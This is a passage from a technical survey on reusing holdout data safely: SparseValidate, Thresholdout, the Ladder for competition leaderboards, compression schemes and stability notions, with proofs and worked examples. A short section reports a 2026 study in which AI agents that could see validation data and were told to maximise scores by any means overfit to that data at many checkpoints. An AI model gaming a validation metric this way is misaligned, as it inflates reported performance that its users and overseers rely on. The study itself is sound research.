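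In return, max-information covers differential privacy too. For a mechanism that satisfies it with parameter ε and no additive allowance, Dwork and colleagues bound the max-information by ε n log₂ e bits, whatever the distribution. For independent sample elements they prove a β′-approximate bound of

$$\log_2 e\,\Big(\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta')}{2}}\Big)\ \text{bits}.$$

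If the clinic publishes an error rate with Laplace noise of typical size 0.01, then ε is 0.01. The first bound is then 144 bits, and the second, with β′ = 0.01, is 3.1 bits. Max-information adds up over successive steps, as description lengths do, and so do the slacks. An analyst can therefore combine short outputs and differentially private ones in any order, except that order matters for private mechanisms that need the additive allowance δ′. Rogers and colleagues bounded the max-information of these mechanisms when the sample elements are independent. They also constructed a case in which a short output followed by such a mechanism reveals the entire sample. The bound doesn't apply in that case because the elements are no longer independent given the short output.

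### SparseValidate

Ten thousand yes/no answers make a 10,000-bit transcript, far too long for the theorem to be useful. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm SparseValidate shortens the transcript by limiting the number of "yes" answers. The analyst explores the training data freely and sends yes/no questions about the holdout, phrased so that "yes" means a failure, such as whether a rule's holdout error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than 0.05. SparseValidate returns the true answer each time and stops after B failures or m questions, whichever comes first.

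A transcript with few failures is short, because one need only list where the failures occurred. Before question i there are i − 1 answers, of which at most B are failures, so the number of possible transcripts is at most

$$\ell_i=\sum_{j=0}^{\min(i-1,\,B)}\binom ij\;\le\;m^B.$$

If a question fixed in advance would fail on a fresh holdout with probability at most β_i, the question the analyst asks at step i fails with probability at most ℓ_i β_i.

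With 10,000 questions and at most 10 failures, the largest term of the sum is the number of ways to place 10 failures among 10,000 positions. Its base-2 logarithm is about 111 bits (10 × 13.29 for the positions, minus 21.79 because their order doesn't matter). The table shows the gap the theorem then guarantees for the analyst's next rule, with a holdout of 10,000 records and δ = 0.01.

| What the analyst has seen from the holdout | Bits | Guaranteed gap |
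|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.016 |
| Three 10-bit answers | 30 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 yes/no answers with at most 10 failures | 111 | 0.064 |
| 100 error rates rounded to two decimals | 666 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 yes/no answers without a limit on failures | 10,000 | 0.59 |

Adding ln 10,000 to the numerator makes the guarantee hold for all 10,000 questions at once and raises the gap from 0.064 to 0.068. If the clinic had fixed all 10,000 rules in advance, the gap would have been 0.027.

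The analyst can ask almost any kind of question, even one whose answer could be reversed by changing one record. For example, SparseValidate could fit a complicated model to the holdout and report whether its parameters are close to those from the training data. But the analyst has to ask questions that rarely fail, and a failure shows only that something is wrong, not what the correct value is. Returning a value to two decimals with each failure would add about 66 bits in the example and raise the gap from 0.064 to 0.080.

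### Thresholdout and the holdout experiment

Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, Thresholdout, relies on differential privacy. The analyst submits a function that gives each record a number between 0 and 1, to learn its true average. Thresholdout computes the average on the training data and on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget of B failures.

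They tested it on artificial data modelled on Freedman's. Each run had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, with 10,000 attributes per record. The attributes were independent draws from a normal distribution, and the labels were coin flips, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst computed the correlation of every attribute with the label on both sets. It kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 0.01 in size, the typical size of a chance correlation here. It then had the attributes with the largest training correlations vote on the label.

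With 500 attributes, the rule scored above 63% on both the training data and the holdout, but 50% on fresh data. The 63% can be checked by hand. About 5% of the attributes, roughly 500, pass both tests by luck. These have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, and a vote among 500 such attributes is right 63% of the time on the holdout. The analyst never trained on the holdout, but did use it to choose among some 3,200 attributes that had looked promising on the training data. Specifying which 500 survived takes about 2,000 bits, for which the theorem guarantees a gap of no more than 0.26. The actual gap was 0.13, half the worst-case bound.

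When the analyst queried the holdout through Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04, the overfitting to the holdout disappeared. Chance differences between the training and holdout correlations are typically about 0.014, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training value and revealed almost nothing about the holdout. The final rule then did much better on the training data than on the holdout, and Thresholdout's output showed the gap. In a further experiment, the researchers shifted 20 attributes slightly towards the label, which made an accuracy of about 61% possible. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good rule.

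The number of failures Thresholdout can tolerate grows almost as the square of the holdout size, while for SparseValidate it grows only in proportion to the size. But Thresholdout handles only averages and similar quantities that no single record can change much, and its main guarantee needs independent records. SparseValidate accepts any yes/no question and makes no assumption about the distribution.

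For modest numbers of failures, counting bits also gives better constants. With 10,000 questions, 10 failures and δ = 0.01, a holdout of about 18,300 records is enough to keep every average within 0.05 of the truth under SparseValidate. The 2015 proof for Thresholdout, taken literally, requires about 93 million records to guarantee answers within 0.05. The number is so large because the proof uses very little noise, about 0.00003 in size, which can hide a single record only in an enormous holdout. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, and in their experiment they added far more noise, about 0.01.

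### Leaderboards

Machine learning competitions reuse a holdout on a large scale, because a public leaderboard scores every entry's predicted labels against the same hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to exploit this without any knowledge of the subject. A competitor submits many random sets of labels, keeps those that score better than chance and submits their majority vote. After m submissions scored on n hidden labels, the leaderboard overstates the final entry's accuracy by an amount of order √(m/n). With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the overstatement is about 11 percentage points.

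Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if an entry beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed step η, and then rounds the score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score again. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. Recording when each one happened and what score it received takes at most

$$\Big(\frac1\eta+2\Big)\log_2\frac{4m}{\eta}\ \text{bits}$$

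in total. The published score can then be wrong by η because of the steps, and by a further amount of order √(log(m/η)/(ηn)) because of the bits revealed. Larger steps increase the first error and reduce the second. Balancing them gives an error of order

$$\Big(\frac{\log(mn)}{n}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The Ladder's error is the difference between the published score and the true error rate of the best entry so far. The Ladder doesn't estimate the other entries' error rates, so it avoids a known limit on adaptive questions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions of a general kind from n data points.

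The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but the constants are not small. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 labels, the best step size is about 0.05, which guarantees an error of at most 0.16. Leading entries usually differ by far less. The bound assumes that each competitor has one account. If someone has M accounts, their transcripts add up, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to M.

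No method can achieve an error below order √(log m / n), even for entries fixed in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added noise to the Ladder and used differential privacy to reduce the error to about n^(−2/5). He also proved that no algorithm whose published scores stay close to the measured ones, as the original Ladder's do, can achieve an error below order n^(−1/3).

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets the step by a significance test, using 1,785 real entries from a contest on the competition platform Kaggle. It produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. There was little overfitting in that contest to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it helps. Such contests seem to be typical. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found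 little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason is that an analyst who uses the holdout only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is, in effect, following the Ladder.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea on AI agents that write and train models. The agents learned only whether each new model beat their best so far. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible transcripts by the seventh improvement, so 24 bits are enough to identify one. For 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the generalisation gap is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. On all eight data sets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

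Bertran and colleagues also had an agent summarise its strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent without access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. When they instead let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints had a gap of more than 10% between validation and holdout performance. Fresh agents could not reproduce any of these 38 results from a summary of up to 128 tokens.

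Other work applies the same counting to agents that modify themselves. *VERSE* (2026) counts the possible values of the feedback an agent receives, and *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts the states an agent can reach when only accepted updates change it. All these guarantees require that the analyst have no other access to the holdout. If a language model saw the validation examples during training, the transcript does not contain all the information the model has about them. Bertran and colleagues note that their experiments cannot fully rule out such exposure.

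## Whether the guarantee survives further use of the output, 2016 to 2018

The early bounds for schemes that keep k elements apply only to the rebuilt rule. But besides applying a published rule to new patients, analysts look at where its cut-off lies and use that to choose their next question about the same records.

An accurate output can be dangerous when people use it to choose further questions about the same data. Suppose a clinic uses 10,000 patient records to find a good cut-off for a measurement, then writes all the records into the cut-off's decimals from the twentieth place onwards before publishing it. The cut-off moves by less than 10⁻¹⁹, so its error rate is practically unchanged, and bounds based on the VC dimension still hold because they cover every cut-off. But anyone who reads the digits can recover the records and ask what proportion of patients have a measurement on that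 list. The answer is 100% in the sample and practically zero among new patients. Ligett and Shenfeld use this extreme case to show that ordinary generalisation is not enough when analysts reuse data.

Smith (2017) points out in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that an exact average can leak the sample without any tampering. Suppose measurements have eight decimals, and the 100 million possible values are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The analyst asks for the average of a function that gives value number j the score 10⁻⁵ʲ. Apart from a shift of four places, each block of five digits in the exact answer counts the records with one value. Rounding the answer to six decimals prevents this. A rounded answer takes 20 bits, so the description-length theorem of Dwork and colleagues guarantees a gap of at most 0.031 for the next question (with δ = 0.01, as in all the examples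 below).

### Robust generalisation

Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, turned this protection into a definition. Let an analyst see the output M(S) of a mechanism, but not the sample S, and use it in any way at all to pick a yes/no question q about single records. Write q(S) for the proportion of the sample with the answer yes, and q(D) for the probability of a yes from a new record. The mechanism has *robust generalisation* with gap t and confidence parameter δ if, for every distribution and every analyst,

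$$\Pr\big[\,|q(S)-q(D)|>t\,\big]\;\le\;\delta.$$

Post-processing preserves this property. If one analyst computes a result from M(S) and passes on only that result, the next analyst can do nothing that the first could not have done, and the definition already covers everything the first could do.

Short outputs have robust generalisation by the 2015 theorem, and so do the outputs of differentially private mechanisms. Cummings and colleagues added compression schemes. Their proof gives the analyst more than the published rule, namely the k kept elements themselves. The analyst's method then turns k elements into a question, so it is just another reconstruction function. The 1986 proof never required the reconstruction function to aim at accurate predictions, so it covers the analyst's question too. With Hoeffding's inequality, it gives

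$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom nk+\ln(2/\delta)}{2(n-k)}}+\frac kn.$$

The bound includes the k/n term because the analyst knows the kept elements exactly and can choose a question that is misleading about all of them. At n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.027 for the cut-off at the smallest yes measurement (k = 1) and 0.045 for the rectangle (k = 4).

Cummings and colleagues state the gap as having order

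$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n/\delta)}{n}}\qquad\text{for } n\ge 8k\ln(2n/\delta).$$

Their constants are larger, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 for the rectangle takes about 130,000 records, compared with about 7,800 under the formula above. Both guarantees are weaker than the one for the rule itself (0.0014 for the cut-off), because an analyst's question need not have a perfect score on the sample.

The theorem applies to support vector machines and other compressing algorithms unchanged. It also covers a task that the two earlier methods cannot handle. Suppose that the clinic must return a cut-off and that measurements can be any number. If the clinic chooses from a finite list, the patients can be split evenly between two measurements that both lie between neighbouring cut-offs on the list, with the true cut-off separating the two groups. Every cut-off on the list then gives both groups the same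 label and is wrong about half of the patients. Differentially private algorithms that return a cut-off fail too, because the number of records they need grows, though extremely slowly, with the number of possible measurements. The one-record scheme needs no limit on the measurements. This showed that robust generalisation makes more learning tasks possible than differential privacy does, which settled a question that Dwork and colleagues had left open.

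### Subsampling and boosting

Cummings and colleagues wanted a result for every learnable class, including those with no obvious small compression scheme. In an *approximate* compression scheme, the rebuilt rule may fit the sample slightly worse than the best rule in the class. The simplest such scheme keeps k records chosen at random and returns the rule that fits them best.

The choice of k involves a trade-off. The returned rule's error on the full sample exceeds the best possible by about √(d/k), where d is the VC dimension, and this falls as k grows. The gap for later questions is about √(k ln(n/δ)/n), which rises with k. They are equal when k is about √(dn/ln(n/δ)), and each is then about

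$$\Big(\frac{d\ln(n/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

For d = 4 and 10,000 records, the clinic would keep 54 records and each of the two errors would be about 0.27, ignoring constants. Halving the errors would take roughly sixteen times as many records, compared with four times as many at a square-root rate.

*Boosting* fits a rule to a small subsample, gives more weight to the elements that the rule mislabels, draws the next subsample according to the new weights, and repeats. It predicts by a majority vote of all the rules. If some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, the vote's error on the sample shrinks by a constant factor each round. An error rate below 1/n means no mistakes, so a number of rounds proportional to ln n is enough to label the whole sample correctly. Each subsample has a size proportional to d, so keeping them all takes about d ln n elements.

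David, Moran and Yehudayoff worked this out in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (2016), with some smaller logarithmic factors, and extended it to the agnostic case. They also proved that every agnostically learnable class has an approximate scheme whose size depends on the permitted error but not on n. Cummings and colleagues used their boosting scheme to prove that every learnable class has a learning algorithm that generalises robustly, with a gap of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. The theorem requires n to be at least 16 d ln d ln³(n/δ), which for d = 4 is about half a million records. It isn't needed for rectangles, which have a scheme with k = 4.

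### Several compressing steps in turn

Suppose the clinic runs one compression scheme, examines the rule, and then chooses a second scheme to run on the same records. The k₁ elements that the first scheme keeps are enough to rebuild the first rule. That rule determines which scheme comes next, and the k₂ elements that the second scheme keeps are enough to rebuild the second rule. The two steps together are therefore a compression scheme of size k₁ + k₂. The sizes add in the same way over any number of steps, however the analyst chooses them.

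If the clinic fits ten rectangles in this way, each time choosing which two measurements to use after seeing the earlier results, the total size is 40. The selection term is ten times as large as for one rectangle, and the gap for any later question is at most 0.135, about three times the bound for one rectangle.

Smith expresses the loss in bits, as is done for max-information, which also adds up over steps. The kept records reveal at most log₂(n choose k) bits about the records that the scheme dropped. If an event about the dropped records has probability β when fixed in advance, it has probability at most (n choose k)β when the analyst chooses it after seeing the kept records. This bound covers significance tests as well as averages. If the clinic publishes one record out of 10,000 and an analyst uses it to design a test on the other 9,999, a significance level of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005,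 keeps the false-positive rate within 5%.

Because the compression sizes add, a long analysis needs a number of records proportional to the number of steps. For questions about averages, adding random noise to each answer needs fewer records. Smith's survey gives an error of about m^(1/4)/√n for m questions on n records, where each question may depend on earlier answers. With a million records and 10,000 questions, the error is 0.01, ignoring constants. Splitting the records into 10,000 separate samples would give an error of about 0.1. Nissim, Smith and colleagues proved in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018) that no mechanism with robust generalisation can be much more accurate than adding noise, provided that each record has at least about m attributes.

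### Typical stability

Bassily and Freund (2016), in *Typical Stability*, proposed a condition that limits the output's dependence on the whole sample at once. Differential privacy compares a mechanism's outputs on two samples that differ in one element. Typical stability compares its outputs on two samples drawn independently. A mechanism M has typical stability with parameters ε, δ′ and ν if, with probability at least 1 − ν over the draw of S₁ and S₂, every set R of outputs satisfies

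$$\Pr[M(S_1)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S_2)\in R]+\delta',$$

and the same with S₁ and S₂ exchanged. The output can then reveal what nearly all samples have in common, which is information about the distribution, but little about which sample the mechanism received.

The clinic can do this by adding noise in proportion to how much an answer varies from sample to sample. For an average over 10,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality puts that variation within 0.016 for 99% of samples. Differential privacy requires noise in proportion to the effect of a single record, here 0.0001, so its answers to this question can be far more accurate. But a single record can change some quantities, such as an average of incomes, by any amount. Bassily and Freund's method works for these too, and for records that depend on one another, as long as the answer is known to vary little between samples.

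Their main lemma has the same form as the bound from max-information. When ε is below 1 and ν below 0.1, the probability that reused data mislead the analyst is at most e^ε times the probability with fresh data, plus δ′ + 5ν. For a b-bit output, the factor is 2ᵇ and nothing is added. However, typical stability and a short output do not imply each other. A noisy average can be typically stable even if its output has endless digits. A mechanism that reports whether more than half of a sample of fair coin flips are heads outputs only one bit, but it is not typically stable, because two independent samples give opposite answers about half the time. Cummings and colleagues use this example to show that robust generalisation does not imply perfect generalisation, their name for the version of typical stability for independent elements. The clinic's cut-off is not typically stable either, because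 two samples practically never have the same smallest yes measurement.

Typical stability survives post-processing. It also survives combining several steps, but the guarantee weakens. ε grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. The combined bound also depends on the square root of the failure probability, so a failure probability of one in a million per step gives an overall bound of at least one in a thousand. Ligett and Shenfeld later proved that typical stability and compression each imply a weaker condition, local statistical stability.

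### Safe mechanisms that are unsafe together

Robust generalisation follows from all these conditions but, unlike them, does not always survive combination. Nissim and colleagues, who call it post hoc generalisation, proved this with a counterexample, a mechanism called Encrypermute that uses the order of the sample elements as a secret key. Averages over a sample do not depend on the order of its elements, and when the elements are independent draws, every order is equally likely.

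For a small example, let the records be whole numbers from 0 to 99, beginning 47, 12, 88, 30, 65. Five different numbers can come in 120 orders. If we number these from 0 to 119 in dictionary order, this one is number 52. The sixth record is 91. The mechanism adds 91 and 52, subtracts 120 because the sum is over 119, and publishes 23. Someone who sees only the 23 learns nothing about which numbers the sample contains, because for any sixth record exactly one of the 120 equally likely orders produces 23. But someone who also knows the first five records in order can work out the 52 and recover the 91. (If the sample contains repeated values, the mechanism publishes a random number instead.)

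The other mechanism publishes the first few records in order. These positions are fixed in advance, so the bound has no selection term. If the mechanism publishes 100 of 10,000 records, the gap for a later question is at most 0.026. Encrypermute alone is even safer because its output is independent of the sample's contents. Its bound is 0.016, the same as for a question fixed before the data arrived.

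Together they reveal the whole sample. The order of 100 records can encode about 525 bits, enough to hide the next two records, which have 66 bits each in this construction. An analyst who has the first 100 records can therefore decode two more. A second copy of Encrypermute uses the order of this longer list to hide the next few records, and so on. The list grows by about 2.5% with each copy, so about 190 copies are enough. The analyst then asks whether a record is on the list. The answer is yes for every element of the sample and for at most one new record in n⁴, so the gap is almost 1.

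The number of mechanisms needed grows only as the logarithm of n. If analysts have limited computing power and pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume, two mechanisms are enough. A pseudorandom generator stretches the order of a few records into a key long enough to hide all the others, and no efficient analyst can tell the key from a truly random one.

Encrypermute is safe only while the order of the records is random to the analyst, which is no longer true once the first 100 are published in order. By contrast, a compression scheme of size k keeps at most k elements of any sample, whatever earlier steps have revealed, so the sizes of successive schemes can be added. Encrypermute has no small scheme, because rebuilding the first copy's output takes either 525 bits or the hundred or so records that went into it, and the later copies need more, until the total covers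 the whole sample.

Adding the compression sizes gives a guarantee for the combined output only if every step is a compression scheme. The mechanism that published the first 100 records was a compression scheme, but its output was the key to all the other records. So a clinic that releases a few records under a compression guarantee may lose that guarantee if it then runs another mechanism on the same data, even one that has robust generalisation on its own.

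## Compression implies local statistical stability, 2019

The clinic's one-record cut-off is safe to publish, but it satisfies neither differential privacy nor typical stability. Either condition is enough to protect later questions, but both exclude some harmless mechanisms. In 2019 Ligett and Shenfeld found a weaker condition, local statistical stability, that still protects later questions and is close to necessary. Compression schemes satisfy it.

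### Stability loss

The *stability loss* of an output measures how far it moves an observer's belief about a randomly chosen sample element. Let p(x) be the probability that this element equals x before any output appears, and p(x | y) the probability after the observer sees the output y. The loss is the statistical distance between these two distributions,

$$\ell(y)=\sum_{x:\;p(x\mid y)>p(x)}\big(p(x\mid y)-p(x)\big).$$

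The sum is over the records that the observer now finds more likely than before. The probability of any event changes by at most ℓ(y). For example, if 30% of new patients have a "no" label and the published output has a loss of 0.02, the observer gives a patient drawn at random from the sample a probability between 28% and 32% of having that label.

A mechanism has *local statistical stability* with parameters ε and δ if, for every set R of outputs,

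$$\sum_{y\in R}\Pr[Y=y]\,\big(\ell(y)-\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\delta.$$

The left side is largest when R contains exactly the outputs whose loss is above ε. So the condition limits the probability that the loss exceeds ε, multiplied by the average excess when it does. For the one-record cut-off and ε = 0.0005, the loss exceeds ε in about 0.7% of samples, by 0.0001 on average, so δ is about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

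If the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the condition holds, because the loss is never greater than 1. Conversely, if the condition holds, then by Markov's inequality the loss exceeds ε + c with probability at most δ/c, for any c > 0. Ligett and Shenfeld use this with c = ε.

### Post-processing and composition

Any post-processing, even randomised, preserves local statistical stability with the same ε and δ. If several outputs of the mechanism can lead to the same final result u, an observer who sees only u has a belief that is a weighted average of the beliefs those outputs would produce. The distance of an average from p is at most the average distance, so merging outputs cannot increase the total excess over ε. Uniform stability lacks this property, as *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) points out.

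The observer's belief moves once with each output. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the first belief to the last is at most the sum of the distances moved. Ligett and Shenfeld conclude that if each step i satisfies the condition with ε_i and δ_i, the whole sequence satisfies it with the sums of the ε_i and of the δ_i, even when the analyst chooses each step after seeing all earlier outputs.

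The theorem requires step i to be stable for every belief about the sample that the earlier outputs could have produced, not just for the original distribution. Encrypermute, the mechanism that uses the order of the records as a secret key, shows why this is needed. A single copy applied to independent records has a stability loss of zero, but once another mechanism has published the first 100 records in order, the losses of successive copies add up to almost 1.

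A second theorem gives a slower rate of growth when the average loss of a step is much smaller than ε_i. If α_i is a bound on the expected loss of step i, the sequence is stable, for any δ′ between 0 and 1, with

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta')\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}+\sum_i\alpha_i
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\delta=\delta'+\sum_i\frac{\delta_i}{\varepsilon_i}.$$

For 1,000 steps with ε_i = 0.001 and an average loss of at most 0.0001, the first theorem gives ε = 1, which is vacuous. With δ′ = 0.01, the second gives ε = 0.29, but its δ contains each δ_i multiplied by 1,000, so the δ_i must be tiny.

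Both theorems are hard to use in practice because most stability guarantees assume that the sample elements are independent, and after one output they usually no longer are. *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (Shenfeld and Ligett, 2021) gives this as the reason local statistical stability had led to no new algorithms. It replaces that notion with a stricter condition that compares the outputs for two samples differing in one element. How much the outputs may differ depends on how differently the analyst's questions treat the two elements. This condition composes much as differential privacy does.

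Short descriptions avoid the difficulty because their lengths or compression sizes add up. One can therefore treat the whole analysis as a single mechanism acting on the original, independent sample, and bound its stability loss once.

### Necessary and sufficient, up to one question

Suppose an analyst asks m questions, each about the average of a function that gives every record a number between 0 and 1. The analyst may choose each question after seeing earlier answers. A mechanism can easily return answers close to the sample averages, for instance by computing them and adding a little noise, but the analyst needs answers close to the true averages.

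Ligett and Shenfeld prove that if answers are stable and close to the sample averages, they are also likely to be close to the true averages. For functions of this kind, their theorem assumes that the sequence of m answers is stable with ε = t/4 and a slack of t²δ/1200, and that all answers are within t/8 of the sample averages, except with probability tδ/300. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all answers are within t of the true averages.

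In their proof, Ligett and Shenfeld consider running the whole analysis on about 1/δ independent samples and selecting the worst answer. If a single run had error above t with probability above δ, the worst answer would have error above t at least about 63% of the time, so its expected error would be large. But stability keeps the expected error small, because running many copies multiplies only the slack and leaves ε unchanged. They suspect that a stability notion whose ε grew with the number of copies could not give high-probability guarantees.

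The 2021 paper contains a shorter argument. Given the full list of answers V, the expected sample average of a function is its average, or posterior average, under the observer's updated belief.

- The posterior average differs from the true average by at most ℓ(V). If the sequence is stable with ε = t/4 and slack tδ/8, this difference exceeds t/2 with probability at most δ/2, by Markov's inequality.
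- Once V is known, the answer is a fixed number, so its distance from the posterior average is at most its expected distance from the sample average. If the answers lie between 0 and 1 and are within t/4 of the sample averages except with probability tδ/8, this distance exceeds t/2 with probability at most δ/2.

Adding the two distances gives an error of at most t, with probability at least 1 − δ. For t = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and the same ε, the permitted slack is 3,000 times larger than in the 2019 theorem.

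The argument rests on an identity. If K(x) = p(x | V)/p(x) is the factor by which the answers change the probability of x, then

$$\text{posterior average of }f-\text{true average of }f=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X),K(X)\big),$$

where X is a new record. So earlier answers mislead the analyst only if the next question is correlated with what they revealed. For functions between 0 and 1, the covariance is at most ℓ(V). Shenfeld and Ligett also state a bound of ℓ(V) times the function's standard deviation, which is wrong. If the answers raise the probability of a yes from 50% to 75%, the average moves by 0.25 and the loss is 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.5, so the stated bound would be 0.125. The range of the function, which is 1 here, has to take the place of the standard deviation.

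The proof of the converse uses the worst question that someone who has seen V could ask. Let g be 1 for every record that V made less likely and 0 for all others. The true average of g exceeds its posterior average by exactly ℓ(V). For the rule that memorises its sample, for example, g is 1 for patients who are labelled "no" and whose measurement is not on the published list. That describes 30% of new patients and nobody in the sample, so no single answer can be close to both averages.

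Suppose a mechanism's answers to m + 1 questions are within a of the sample averages, and also within a of the true averages, each except with probability 2aδ. Ligett and Shenfeld show that, for a up to 0.1, the first m answers must then be stable with parameters 10a and δ. The extra question is needed because the mth answer can be accurate and still reveal a great deal about the sample, which affects accuracy only if someone uses that answer to choose another question.

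Apart from constants and this one question, stability is equivalent to accuracy on new data for mechanisms that answer close to the sample average. The necessity half requires accuracy for every analyst, including one who knows the distribution and asks g. The equivalence also holds only for questions that average over single records. An analyst who knows the parity of a sample of coin flips can be completely misled by a question about the whole sample, such as whether its parity is odd, even though the stability loss is zero. Max-information, unlike local statistical stability, covers such questions.

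### Outputs of b bits

The derivation below combines known steps into a direct proof for a sample of n independent elements. It is not from Ligett and Shenfeld, who do not treat short outputs separately. They prove that max-information implies local statistical stability, but their theorem requires a max-information of at most 1/3 in natural logarithms (about half a bit), and the bound on the max-information of a b-bit output is always larger than that.

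An output counts as rare if its probability is below δ/2ᵇ. As in the bound on max-information by Dwork and colleagues, rare outputs have a total probability of at most δ.

**The whole sample.** Let y be an output that is not rare. By the same argument as for max-information, every sample s satisfies

$$\frac{\Pr[S=s\mid Y=y]}{\Pr[S=s]}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\Pr[Y=y]}\;\le\;\frac{2^b}{\delta}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is the average logarithm of the ratio on the left over samples drawn from the posterior, so it is at most b ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

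**One element at a time.** Let Dᵢ be the divergence of the posterior of the i-th element from its prior. When the elements are independent before the output appears,

$$D_1+D_2+\dots+D_n\;\le\;b\ln 2+\ln\frac1\delta.$$

The total divergence equals the sum of the Dᵢ plus a nonnegative term that measures how strongly knowing the output makes the elements depend on one another. For the parity of fair coin flips, every Dᵢ is zero and this term is the entire divergence.

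**From divergence to stability loss.** Pinsker's inequality bounds the statistical distance between the i-th element's posterior and prior by √(Dᵢ/2). The belief about a randomly chosen element is the average of the n separate beliefs, so its distance from the prior is at most the average of the n distances. The average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so

$$\ell(y)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{D_i}{2}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^nD_i}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

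Only rare outputs can have a larger loss, and their total probability is at most δ. The mechanism therefore satisfies local statistical stability with this value as ε. For b = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.024, close to the gap of 0.025 that the description-length theorem guarantees for a later question. The only difference between the formulas is that the one for the gap has ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), because it covers errors in both directions.

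The argument also gives a bound for a single output. If an output has probability q, its stability loss is at most √(ln(1/q)/(2n)). For example, if a mechanism reports whether more than half of 10,000 fair coin flips were heads, each answer has a probability of about ½, so the bound is 0.0059. This is close to the true loss of about 0.0040.

Holenstein's *Parallel Repetition* uses the same inequality to study games in which two players who cannot communicate play many independent rounds at once. He shows that knowing the players won some rounds only slightly changes the distribution of the questions in a typical other round. His lemma, credited to an earlier paper by Ran Raz, applies to any event, including "the output is y". The lemma uses a weaker inequality than Pinsker's, so it would give 0.041 where the derivation above gives 0.024.

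The result requires the elements to be independent. If they are all copies of one fair coin flip, a one-bit output can reveal every element, and both possible outputs then have a stability loss of ½, however large n is. The 2015 theorem does not need independence, but stability loss is measured on single elements, and when elements are dependent, one bit of output can give information about all of them.

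### A few kept elements

The bound for b bits does not cover a compression scheme that keeps measurements with endless digits. Ligett and Shenfeld treat this case in their Theorem 4.13. Let a mechanism have a compression scheme of size k, and let the n sample elements be independent. If

$$k\le\frac{n}{9\ln(2n/\delta)},$$

then the mechanism satisfies local statistical stability with parameters ε and δ for every

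$$\varepsilon>11\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Post-processing preserves stability, and the reconstruction function only post-processes the k kept elements, so it is enough to prove this for a mechanism that publishes those elements, denoted w. The proof resembles the one Cummings and colleagues gave for robust generalisation, but it has to turn a statement about beliefs into one about a gap.

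**Separate the kept elements from the others.** Given w, let A be the set of records that have become more likely, so that

$$\ell(w)=p(A\mid w)-p(A).$$

A randomly chosen sample element is one of the kept ones with probability k/n. Even if all the kept elements lie in A, they add at most k/n to p(A | w). The other n − k elements contribute at most the expected fraction of them that lies in A. Hence

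$$\ell(w)\;\le\;\frac kn+\mathbb E\big[G\mid w\big],$$

where

$$G=(\text{fraction of unkept elements in }A)-p(A).$$

The loss G is the generalisation gap, measured on the unkept elements, of the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. For a fixed distribution and mechanism, w determines A and therefore this function. The map from w to the function is thus a reconstruction function, and the bounds for compression schemes cover it even if nobody can compute it.

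**Apply the agnostic compression bound.** No rule needs to fit the data here, so the agnostic case applies. Ligett and Shenfeld use a version from the textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Write L for ln(2n/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

$$G\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{4kL}{n}}+\frac{8kL}{n}.$$

**Return to the definition.** For any set R of possible values of w, the first step gives

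$$\sum_{w\in R}\Pr[w]\big(\ell(w)-\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\max\Big(G-\Big(\varepsilon-\frac kn\Big),\,0\Big)\Big]\;\le\;\Pr\Big[G>\varepsilon-\frac kn\Big].$$

The second inequality holds because G is at most 1. Now choose

$$\varepsilon=\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{4kL}{n}}+\frac{8kL}{n}.$$

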